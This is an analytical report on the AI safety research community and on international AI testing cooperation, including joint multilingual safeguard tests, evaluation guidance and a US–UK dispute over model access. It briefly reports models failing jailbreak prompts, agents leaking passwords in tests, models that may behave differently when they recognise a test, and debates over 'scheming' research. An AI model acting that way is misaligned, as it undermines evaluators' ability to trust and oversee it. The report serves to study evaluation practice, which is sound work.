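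Estimates of the community's size depend on who is counted as a member. AI safety research could be defined as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition conflicts with how people in the field talk about their work. It would include most research on biased algorithms, for example, which many people treat as a separate subject called AI ethics.

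A rough 2025 count found about 1,100 people working full-time at organisations devoted to AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. It left out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who study safety outside such organisations. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 9,634 authors whose relevant papers at twelve major conferences since 2020 were all about safety. ETO, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, used a still broader definition in *Still a drop in the bucket*. It counted about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023 and estimated that they made up only about 2% of all AI research.

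Roytburg and Miller studied how often safety researchers work with ethics researchers. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety terms, such as "loss of control", and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. They found that among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between researchers in the same group.

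If ties formed at random among the safety and ethics authors in this network, about 51% would fall within a group, so 83.1% is a real division. But it probably overstates how separate the fields are. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties were within their own group. These three percentages are exactly consistent if every tie counted joins two people who each belong to one side. Yet 51% of the authors in the network had published on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out these people, who are the most likely to connect the two fields, or assigned them to a side.

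Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between safety and ethics is fragile because it depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced it to zero in both the real and the shuffled networks. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, whatever they write about.

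Distance, counted in steps from one co-author to the next, is a better measure of the division between safety and ethics researchers. Five or fewer steps connect 16.9% of the pairs made up of one researcher from each group, compared with 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random.

Co-authorship shows that two people had at least an opportunity to exchange ideas and methods. It doesn't show that they agree about what makes AI dangerous, or which of them influenced the other. The lack of a co-authorship tie is also weak evidence that people don't talk. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints (papers posted before peer review), and their data never included forum posts, although a lot of safety research appears in these forms.

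Long author lists are a particular problem because a network map links every pair of co-authors. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo, has 30 authors, so it would add as many ties as 435 two-author papers, each by a different pair. The memo states that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation.

### Fellowships and government jobs

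Training programmes spread the community more dependably than joint papers do. MATS, which has offices in Berkeley and London, pairs people early in their careers with established researchers for about twelve weeks. For summer 2026, it received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers.

MATS reports that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. More than 200 work at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, AISI and the research organisations RAND and METR. These figures come from the programme's own advertisement for new applicants. MATS selects people who already want such careers, so many would probably have entered the field anyway.

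In a 2025 survey, MATS alumni most often named better research skills as a benefit (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS cautions that only 123 people answered and that successful alumni were more likely to do so. Even so, the answers suggest that people in this field often get jobs through those they know.

When governments created AI institutes in 2023, they needed staff who could test advanced models, and this community was an obvious place to recruit them. In the rough count of 1,100 workers, about 135 were at AISI, CAISI or the European AI Office, none of which existed before 2023. Paul Christiano, the American institute's head of safety, had worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project.

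Shared training makes it easier for institutes to agree, because their staff may have learned the same methods from the same people. It also makes their agreement less informative. If British and American testers independently reached the same conclusion about a model, that would be fairly strong evidence that the conclusion was right, but the evidence would be much weaker if both had trained under the same mentors.

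The AI summits gave the community access to ministers. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024 and France the third in 2025. Velasco and colleagues credit the early summits with an international declaration on the safety of advanced AI, voluntary commitments from developers and the report that Bengio chairs. They add that the first hosts had AI safety expertise that later hosts might lack. France widened the agenda to subjects such as culture and the future of work.

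In a memo, Velasco and colleagues recommend that future summits keep advanced AI as their core subject, with one track for leading AI countries and companies and a second, more open track on AI's benefits. This would probably make the safety talks more productive, but it would also keep many governments out of them. The recommendation also favours the subject that most of these researchers study.

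### Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists in China and the West have fewer ties to build on. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) maps which countries' AI researchers wrote papers together unusually often between 2017 and 2021. It links the United States with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours and allies. Across all of science, American and Chinese researchers show almost no preference for working with each other, and that slight preference has declined since 2015, according to *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026). Chinese scientists also cite American work far more than American scientists cite Chinese work. Neither study looks at AI safety separately, so ties in that field could be stronger or weaker.

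Organised meetings partly make up for these weak ties. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists discussed "red lines", things that no AI system should be able or allowed to do, and called for global cooperation. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) cites this meeting as an example of scientists continuing to talk despite their governments' rivalry.

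That achievement is modest, and a larger one is hard to show. China attended the Bletchley summit before the Beijing meeting, so the meeting can't be why China joined the international discussion. Chatham House warns that governments can co-opt or reframe the advice of supposedly independent scientists. A Chinese scientist who signs a statement on red lines might have persuaded officials at home, or might have checked first that they wouldn't object.

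Intermediaries do much of the work between meetings. Concordia AI, a small Beijing organisation that specialises in AI safety, employs Kwan Yee Ng, who contributed to both the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus. Ng and a colleague, Brian Tse, also co-wrote the memo on AI summits, as did three experts from Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and a research institute in Shanghai. Pairing each of these five people with each of the memo's 25 other authors gives 125 ties. Because all of these ties depend on five people, the exchange between China and the rest of the world is less broad than the count suggests, and it would shrink quickly if a few of the five stopped taking part.

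More recently, Zeng Yi, the memo's author from the Beijing institute, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University also led the programme behind the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Contributors to this November report include people from the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and Baidu, and one from the British Standards Institution, Britain's national standards body. So a shared view could travel by at least one route from Chinese safety researchers to people who write formal standards in Europe.

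Governments have been slower to connect. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it describes as its counterpart to the AI institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). However, China is not a member of the Network, so its testers do not take part when institutes from ten other governments compare their methods, even though its scientists can help write international reports on AI risk.

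### Is the community too insular?

Critics say that the community's members are too similar and listen mainly to each other. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarises this complaint as ideological homogeneity, which critics attribute to the field's ties with effective altruism and related movements. Building on work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, *Whose Safety?* (2026) connects the community's ideas to eugenics and argues that the community's focus on catastrophe neglects racism against Black people. It also objects that developers design their safety frameworks internally rather than through democratic debate. An idea's origins don't show whether it is true, but they might help explain which harms its supporters tend to overlook.

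Insularity could also lead to bad research. Some researchers have compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with work on ape language fifty years ago, when enthusiastic scientists saw more in the animals' behaviour than was there. They worry that a small group of friends who already expect dangerous AI will interpret ambiguous results as signs of it. Krueger reported that safety researchers outside universities had given him several reasons for avoiding conventional journals and conferences, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

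Defenders reply that the alternatives are not very good. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Overworked reviewers increasingly use chatbots to write their reviews. The community also had little choice at first, since most academics wouldn't take its subject seriously.

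Another reply is that members disagree more than outsiders think. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports a more divided field than critics describe, based on interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. But the interviewer asked people to give their own views rather than defer to others, which would bring out disagreements they might normally keep to themselves. The field has also broadened since the first criticisms, for example by taking up system safety, which considers the people and organisations around software as well as the software itself.

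Cross would probably consider some of these supposed faults strengths, since she expects cohesive communities to have more influence. But a cohesive community can persuade a minister quickly and still be wrong, and its members may notice the error later than anyone else.

Some researchers want to keep the close community but check its work more carefully. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for supporting claims about safety, including independent verification. The code includes a four-level scheme for deciding how much to disclose when the details could help an attacker or reveal a company's secrets. It is meant to let outsiders inspect and challenge the evidence, not to certify that any AI system is safe.

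To see how much the code was needed, Navaie examined ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. Nine discussed their own limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true proportion citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie also judged the papers without a second reviewer. The study didn't compare them with ordinary AI papers, so it doesn't show that safety researchers check each other's work less than other AI researchers do.

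How much the code would reduce insularity depends on who does the checking. Verifiers with the same funders and reading list as the original team would catch mistakes in the code or statistics, but they might well share the team's assumptions about what to look for.

### Which countries are missing

The table uses ETO's figures for English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024. An article counts for every country where one of its authors works, and some articles lack information on their authors' countries.

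| Country | Articles | Share of all safety articles | Share of the most-cited | In the Network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% | Yes |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% | No |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% | Through the EU |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% | Yes |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% | No |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 4% | Yes |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 4% | Yes |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | Not in top ten | Yes |
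| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 2% | Through the EU |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | Not in top ten | Yes |

In ETO's earlier release, the United States accounted for 30% of all safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The apparent fall to 21% is probably due to a change in the data. That 30% would have been about 13,500 American articles, more than ETO now counts for a later period, even though research was growing.

China's position is much stronger in ETO's data than in accounts of the community that start from forums and Western donors. Tsinghua University produced more of the most-cited safety articles than any other institution. ETO also leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so it may understate China's output. But ETO defines safety broadly, and much of this research could be on subjects that have little to do with catastrophe, like making image recognition more reliable. Many of the researchers may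 therefore not belong, or want to belong, to the community that governments consult.

No African or Latin American country is in the top ten. Critics of AI safety who work on bias have a similar problem in their own field. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 1,145 authors of AI bias research in the United States and 241 in China, and finds that poorer countries are largely absent from the network of joint papers.

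International reports include a few more countries at the review stage. Outside reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* included the African Centre for Technology Studies, India's software industry association and AI Safety Asia. Reviewers can correct a draft, but they have less say than its writers over which risks it covers. Kenya, the only African member of the Network, works with governments that can consult hundreds of their own safety researchers. Its officials probably have to get much of their advice from the same British and American experts who advise the other members.

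## What have states agreed about testing AI, and what part did experts play?

The ten members of the Network have agreed on how to run and document one common kind of AI test. They haven't agreed on which dangers to test for or what result should stop a developer from releasing a model. Government testers and other researchers supplied many of the methods, and most of the structure came from an American draft. There is good evidence that experts shaped what the members agreed on, but almost none that experts changed what any government wanted.

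### From safety to measurement

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the Network at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In the founding statement, the signatories sought a "common international understanding" of approaches to AI safety and listed coordinated research, best practices and shared tests as possible work for the institutes. Germany and Italy signed it too, but in September the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place in the Network. The institutes first met as a group in San Francisco that November.

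Ministers therefore decided to cooperate before their testers had worked together as a group, although some pairs of institutes already had agreements. The ministers also had reasons to cooperate that didn't depend on believing AI was dangerous. CSIS pointed out that the EU was about to write detailed rules for the most capable models, that nearly all the developers affected were American, and that the Network would give the United States a forum for talking with the EU's AI Office.

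The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped "safety" from the Network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. It also announced that Britain would coordinate the Network. The American and British institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names. The American institute, CAISI, has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A recent executive order directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

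None of these announcements mentions a new finding about AI. Renaming the Network looks more like a political decision than a response to expert advice, and it also moved the Network towards the subject experts disagree about least.

### Three joint tests

The table describes the main part of each of the Network's three published joint tests, but not the separate cybersecurity tests that Britain led in 2025.

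| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, with Japan | Singapore |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models, working as agents |
| Languages | 14 on one benchmark | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | Three benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, crime, copyright and attempts to trick the model | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information |
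| Main result | Much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba | 85% and 74% of responses acceptable | 46% and 23% of tasks passed |

In the February 2025 test, safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models handled only about half of these prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, one by about 8 percentage points and the other by about 14.

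The testers also wanted to know whether an AI model could do the grading. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* compares an AI judge with human graders. They disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, the model being tested had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the AI judge had treated the warning as sufficient.

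Some differences had causes outside the models, such as national copyright law. One prompt about breaching copyright involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian testers, who were responsible for Cantonese, pointed out in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A response that would be unacceptable in one country could therefore be harmless in another, and a scoring guide can remove that difference only if its writers choose which country's law to apply.

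The July 2025 test gave agents simulated tools and a task. For example, a user might ask an agent to post tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. The agent passed if it left the password out or asked what to do. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates of 33% to 57% across the nine languages for one model and 14% to 35% for the other.

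These figures overstate how dangerous the agents were. An agent also failed a harmless task if it refused to help or couldn't operate the tools, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures. The pass rate therefore mixes danger with incompetence, a problem of construct validity. With only 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the margin of error is also about eight percentage points either way, so smaller gaps between languages could easily be due to chance or bad translation.

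The tests are a more impressive record of experts working out common standards. After the February test, the testers complained that seeing the AI judge's verdicts could influence human graders, so in July the organisers kept the verdicts on a separate sheet. They also used two AI judges instead of one. The testers argued over borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name, and concluded that future tests should settle such questions in advance. The February report had called for several runs in every language, but the main July results again came from a single run.

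Participation was uneven. Adan and colleagues coded what each institute did in the three tests and found that the leaders ran the main tests and built the tools for scoring them. In July, Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, but Singapore ran them. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya's experts were among the people best placed to notice the errors, but they had little control over the scoring. The United States led the first test, commented on part of the second and missed the third. These records probably understate some contributions, because a report may not mention everything an institute did.

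The exercises show that testers from nine or ten governments were converging on what counts as a good test. They are weaker evidence that this convergence led governments to cooperate, because governments had set up the exercises.

### Eight points of consensus and five open questions

The San Diego meeting took place alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and included people from industry and universities. In February 2026 AISI published a list of eight areas on which the members agreed.

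- Testers should decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it.
- They should report their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should choose prompts and settings to suit their purpose, which might be to find the best a model can do or to see how it performs in ordinary use.
- They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
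- They should describe each evaluation separately, including any capability elicitation.
- They should make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists.
- They should estimate uncertainty and make tests resemble real use.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Most of the eight points would also be good advice for testing a medicine or a school curriculum. The point about languages is the most specific to AI, and the members had evidence for it from their own joint tests. None of the eight identifies a danger or explains how AI would cause it, so in Haas's terms they are notions of validity rather than causal beliefs.

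AISI also listed five open questions from discussions with industry. Should evaluations use risk models? What should testers do first when they don't have the resources to do everything? Which details should they keep secret to avoid helping attackers? How flexible should report templates be? How should they test a whole AI system, such as a customer service agent with access to accounts, rather than only the model inside it?

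By July three institutes had each published an essay answering one question, and AISI summarised the essays. France's institute advised testers to begin by asking what decision the results will inform, then run cheap tests to see whether expensive ones are worthwhile. Canada's institute favoured openness, except for things like data on weapons and details of successful jailbreaks. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Each essay gives one institute's opinion, so none is an agreement among the ten.

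AISI listed no essay on risk models, and the question of whether evaluations should use them stayed open. Supporters think these models keep testers focused on concrete scenarios. Others at the San Diego meeting noted that some evaluations, such as scores on public benchmarks, don't measure risk. The Network's July guidance mentions threat models once, as one of several ways to show that a benchmark is relevant. Governments can accept this approach whether they fear terrorists, fear losing control of AI or mainly want their companies to buy reliable software.

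### The July 2026 guidance

NAAIMES wrote its first best practice document for third-party testers, many of whom will be new to testing. The document covers automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers, and assumes the tester will use an existing benchmark.

The tester first writes down why she is testing the model and exactly what she wants to measure. She then surveys the available benchmarks and reads some of their questions. She rejects benchmarks that are too easy or too hard to distinguish between models, and considers whether a model might have seen the answers in training. Once she has chosen a benchmark, she designs the procedure. She must grade every model the same way, but she may give them different prompts if she wants to know the most each can do.

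The next step is capability elicitation. The Network's rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the questions for tuning. With a benchmark of 200 questions, the tester could first use 5 to explore how the model behaves, then tune the prompts and settings on 145 and report the score on the remaining 50. NAAIMES adds that the number of questions in a set usually matters more than the set's share of the total.

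The tester then writes the code, labels each version of it, and tries it on a few questions before paying for a full run. She keeps complete records of what the model received and produced. Finally, she looks for faults, such as whether the model found the answers online, behaved differently because it recognised a test, or was a degraded version run by the company hosting it. NAAIMES says evaluators should report any sign that a model knew it was being tested, but doesn't offer a way to prevent this.

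What the guidance leaves out is at least as important for international agreement. It excludes:

- red-teaming and other tests of safeguards
- tests of agents
- assessments of whether a model can do specialised work as well as a professional
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps someone do a task, compared with, say, an internet search
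- "open-world" evaluations, an emerging field
- advice on building new evaluations
- the interpretation of results.

NAAIMES focused on automated evaluations because new testers will probably run those first, and it may cover other kinds later. But it left out the tests most closely tied to particular fears, such as uplift studies for biological weapons and propensity tests for loss of control. It also left out how to interpret results, so its members didn't have to say what score would be alarming.

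The vocabulary shows a change of emphasis since Seoul. In the main text, the word "safety" appears only in names and titles, and the stated aim is "trusted adoption". The text also contains no specific advice on testing in different languages, although the members had made this one of their eight points five months earlier and had run two joint tests on it.

### Who is in the bibliography?

The guidance ends with a list of 27 works, which helps trace whose ideas the drafters had available. The list names authors but mostly omits their employers, so the count below follows a rule. A work published by a government body or non-profit is counted under that publisher. Any other paper is counted under AISI if at least one author was among the British contributors to the July 2025 joint test, and under a university if its authors have publicly identified it as their research there. The rest are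 unclassified.

| Source | Works |
|---|---|
| US government (NIST, including CAISI) | 3 |
| UK government (AISI) | 3 |
| Singapore government | 2 |
| European Commission | 1 |
| AISI and CAISI jointly | 1 |
| Non-profits (METR 2, RAND 1) | 3 |
| Other papers with at least one AISI author | 5 |
| Princeton University | 1 |
| Unclassified papers | 8 |

At least 15 of the 27 works therefore come wholly or partly from the members' own governments. This count may be low because the rule misses AISI staff who didn't work on that joint test. No developer published any of the 27 in its own name, but that is weak evidence of how many authors work for one, since the unclassified papers have dozens of authors.

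C. Ududec is an author of seven works on the list, M. Dubois and Sayash Kapoor of five each, and H. Coppock, L. Luettgau and H. Wallach of four each. The list contains 15 research papers, counting the joint one from AISI and CAISI, and at least 12 of them have Ududec, Kapoor or Wallach as an author. Haas told researchers to look for this sort of overlap. These six people appear to form two clusters, though, since none of Wallach's four papers has any of the other five as a co-author.

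The co-authors evidently agree on how to check tests of AI, though they don't all share a view of its dangers. Kapoor, who sees AI as a normal technology, wrote four of his five papers with Ududec, and three of those with Dubois as well. Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan wrote one paper, on why testers must read the logs of what agents do, with Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a defender of the AI safety community.

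A work's inclusion in the bibliography doesn't show that it influenced the guidance. Twelve of the 27 works, including all four of Wallach's, appear only in the bibliography. Others appear in the text only as further reading on subjects that the guidance excludes. The many British entries may simply be the drafters citing their own country's work, since AISI had announced in February that Britain would lead the work of turning the consensus into detailed guidance.

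Specific pieces of advice are better evidence of the experts' influence than the totals. NAAIMES refers readers to AISI's 2025 protocol for capability elicitation when it advises dividing test questions three ways. Ten governments were therefore recommending an idea about a year after testers at one institute wrote it down. The passage on construct validity probably has an academic source. It switches from the guidance's usual word, "construct", to "phenomenon", which suggests that the drafters adapted it from another text. The most likely source is Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmark articles, which is listed first in the bibliography and whose co-authors include Ududec and Luettgau.

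The table below compares each member's role in the joint tests, as Adan and colleagues coded it, with the number of works its government published. The joint paper counts once for Britain and once for the United States. A member counts as leading a test if it led any part of it.

| Member | Joint tests led | Joint tests in which it ran models | Works in the bibliography |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 4 |
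| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the ten members published nothing on the list. The bibliography also omits the reports of the Network's joint tests, the members' largest piece of shared research. This may be because the later tests mostly concerned safeguards and agents, which the guidance excludes. The guidance still includes some of the tests' lessons, such as checking an AI judge against human graders. The drafters could have learned this from the joint tests, but many other researchers had reached the same conclusion.

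### How much of the text is American?

The main alternative to the shared-expertise explanation is that the United States wrote a draft and other countries followed it. On 30 January 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations, for comment. The Network published its consensus areas two weeks later and its guidance in July.

The Network's guidance closely resembles the American draft. The draft has three stages: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, implementing and running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The guidance covers the first two, under nearly the same headings. Princeton University's comments on the draft refer to its practices by number, which allows a more detailed comparison. The draft's second stage has four practices, starting with designing the protocol and ending with debugging, and the matching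 part of the guidance has four sections that start and end with the same topics. Both documents use comparability, external validity and cost control as design principles. The guidance mentions the American draft ten times in its main text, mostly to refer readers to it for more detail.

The drafters used the American text before it was final. The Network's guidance cites the initial public draft, and many of the web references in its bibliography have an access date of 27 March, four days before the US consultation closed.

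The US government has also claimed credit. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including the draft. It adds that CAISI takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will keep advocating for US interests. A government agency has a motive to describe an international agreement as its own work, so this statement alone would be weak evidence, but the structure of the guidance makes the claim believable.

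However, the Network followed the American lead only in part. It prefers AISI's term "capability elicitation" and merely notes that NIST calls it "performance optimisation". Its most detailed advice on elicitation comes from Britain. It also left out most of the third American stage, on analysis and reporting, but kept a few points such as giving margins of error. This selectiveness suggests that the other members were not simply endorsing American practice.

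An American lead wouldn't rule out expert influence either. NIST based its draft on CAISI's experience of testing models with leading US AI organisations and on research at NIST and elsewhere, so the draft is itself the work of experts. According to Adler, the ideas behind nuclear arms control also began in a purely American community. The important question is why the other nine accepted the text. They may have found it convincing, or they may have cared more about having a common method than about which one, and accepted this draft because it was the only detailed one available.

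One episode suggests that recognised expertise wasn't enough. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues at Princeton University had run more than 500 benchmark tests on 14 models and found that reliability was improving much more slowly than capability. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always fail the same tasks, which its owner can plan for, or might fail different ones each day. In their comments on the American draft, the researchers asked for consistency to become a design principle alongside comparability and cost, and for repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

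The Network's guidance, published over three months later, doesn't include reliability among its design principles. It advises testers to run several trials of each question but to balance the number against their budget, which is close to the approach the researchers had criticised in the American draft. It cites their study only as further reading about agents, which shows that counting citations can exaggerate influence. This isn't a clear case of governments rejecting advice, because the researchers had addressed their request to NIST, not the Network, and most of their evidence was about agents.

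### Which steps left evidence?

The best-documented step in Haas's theory is that experts took official posts. Dubois and Coppock, for example, wrote research papers, worked on a joint test as part of the British team, and appear repeatedly in the bibliography of a text that Britain coordinated. There is also clear evidence that testers share notions of validity and that some of their specific ideas reached the final guidance.

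The order of events gives the theory less support. Of the 27 works in the bibliography, three date from 2024 and the other 24 from 2025 or 2026, after the Network was founded. Researchers in a fast-moving field cite recent work, and many of these authors had probably held similar views for years. But by then many of them worked for governments, so the list can't show that expert agreement came before official cooperation.

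The published record does not show that the members shared a causal belief. They left risk models open and wrote guidance that works without one. The public documents also don't show any minister or senior official changing position after hearing from the testers. Governments gave reasons for taking part, such as public trust, adoption of AI and national influence, that they could have held without any expert's help. Internal memos might show that experts had more influence.

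It is also unclear how much the agreement changed behaviour. The guidance is advice to outside testers, and doesn't commit the ten governments to follow it in their own work or to accept each other's results. Of the six degrees of agreement, the Network has reached shared vocabulary, joint tests and published best practice. These three burden states the least and give them the least reason to cheat.

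Dunlop's distinction between means and ends fits this record fairly well. Governments decided to cooperate, chose the Network's purpose and later changed it, while experts worked out how to run the tests. Experts had real influence over the methods because ministers have no opinion on technical details such as how many questions to reserve for the final score.

The next subjects will make it harder to separate methods from beliefs about danger. AISI expects the members to focus on agents. The United States has already moved on to uplift, with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which announced another draft for comment on 24 November. ("SI" is the new official abbreviation for super intelligence.) An uplift study must specify whom the model might help and what they would be trying to do. If the Network writes common guidance on these studies, its members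 will need either a risk model they all accept or a reason to use the American one.

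## Why do governments split when their experts agree?

Governments whose experts agree on how to test AI can still disagree about who may do the testing, who should write the rules and whether to have international rules at all. In 2025 and 2026 the United States split with Britain, its closest partner in testing, and with most UN members over such questions. Domestic politics and national security explain most of these splits better than disagreement about risk does. This is evidence against a strong version of Haas's theory, in which shared expert beliefs are enough to make governments agree, but less so against a weaker version, because the experts mostly agree about methods, which governments rarely disputed.

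### Britain loses access to American models and gets it back

AISI can test a model before release only if the developer shares it. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September 2026 without sharing it with AISI. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, and it gave American testers access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had received the model. He also pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

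Later that month, Politico reported the apparent reason. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and had the same policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

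The timing was awkward for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was at the UN in New York that week proposing a single set of global principles and standards for AI, with a leading role for AISI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Yet Burnham also announced a new partnership with the United States to use AI to protect critical infrastructure, according to *Andy Burnhamas*, a report on the Lithuanian site klaipeda.diena.lt. The two governments were extending their cooperation on one part of AI security while restricting it on another.

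On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan confirmed the reversal the next day and said a recent summit with King Charles had got ministers and technology executives talking. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reports.

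Less than three weeks passed between the first reports of the request and its reversal. British and American testers can hardly have changed their beliefs about AI and then changed them back in that time, so their shared beliefs explain neither the request nor the reversal. Those beliefs may explain why there was cooperation to restore. AISI had written about testing with its American counterpart, and developers had voluntarily shared models with it, presumably because they found its results useful. Without that record, Narayan would have had much less to lobby for. But the long alliance between the two countries could have given him a similar opportunity, and the reports of the reversal credit a minister and a king without mentioning any testers.

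Security is the best explanation for the original request. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever has it first, so even a short delay would give American agencies time to repair their own systems. According to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Anthropic said at the launch that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as soon as possible, which suggests a delay rather than a ban. A delay would also explain how AISI came to test Astra, if American agencies had tested it first. British officials suspected a commercial motive, and told the Financial Times that the Mythos decision pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. But the request came from the government, and it isn't clear what a developer would gain by refusing AISI's tests.

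The reversal is harder to explain as a security decision. If American agencies had just finished their reviews, they could have let AISI have those models and kept the policy. Diplomacy seems a more likely explanation, perhaps helped by a change of mood in Washington. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* describes the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

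### Paris and the end of "safety" in Washington

The United States began moving away from its partners well before this dispute. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the European Union, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Both had signed the Bletchley declaration alongside China fifteen months earlier.

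The two governments gave very different reasons. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. A researcher who recorded only the signatures would put the two governments on the same side and miss that the British were complaining, in effect, that the text did too little.

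Domestic politics is the best explanation for the American refusal, and expert opinion is a poor one. The main change since Bletchley was the president, who had taken office three weeks before the summit and had already revoked his predecessor's policy on AI safety. Vance's concern for the industry suggests that commercial advantage mattered too. Britain's motives are less clear. Many safety researchers would have agreed with its stated reason, since France had widened the summit's agenda well beyond safety. But if Britain wanted a good relationship with the new president, it had a reason to refuse whatever the text contained.

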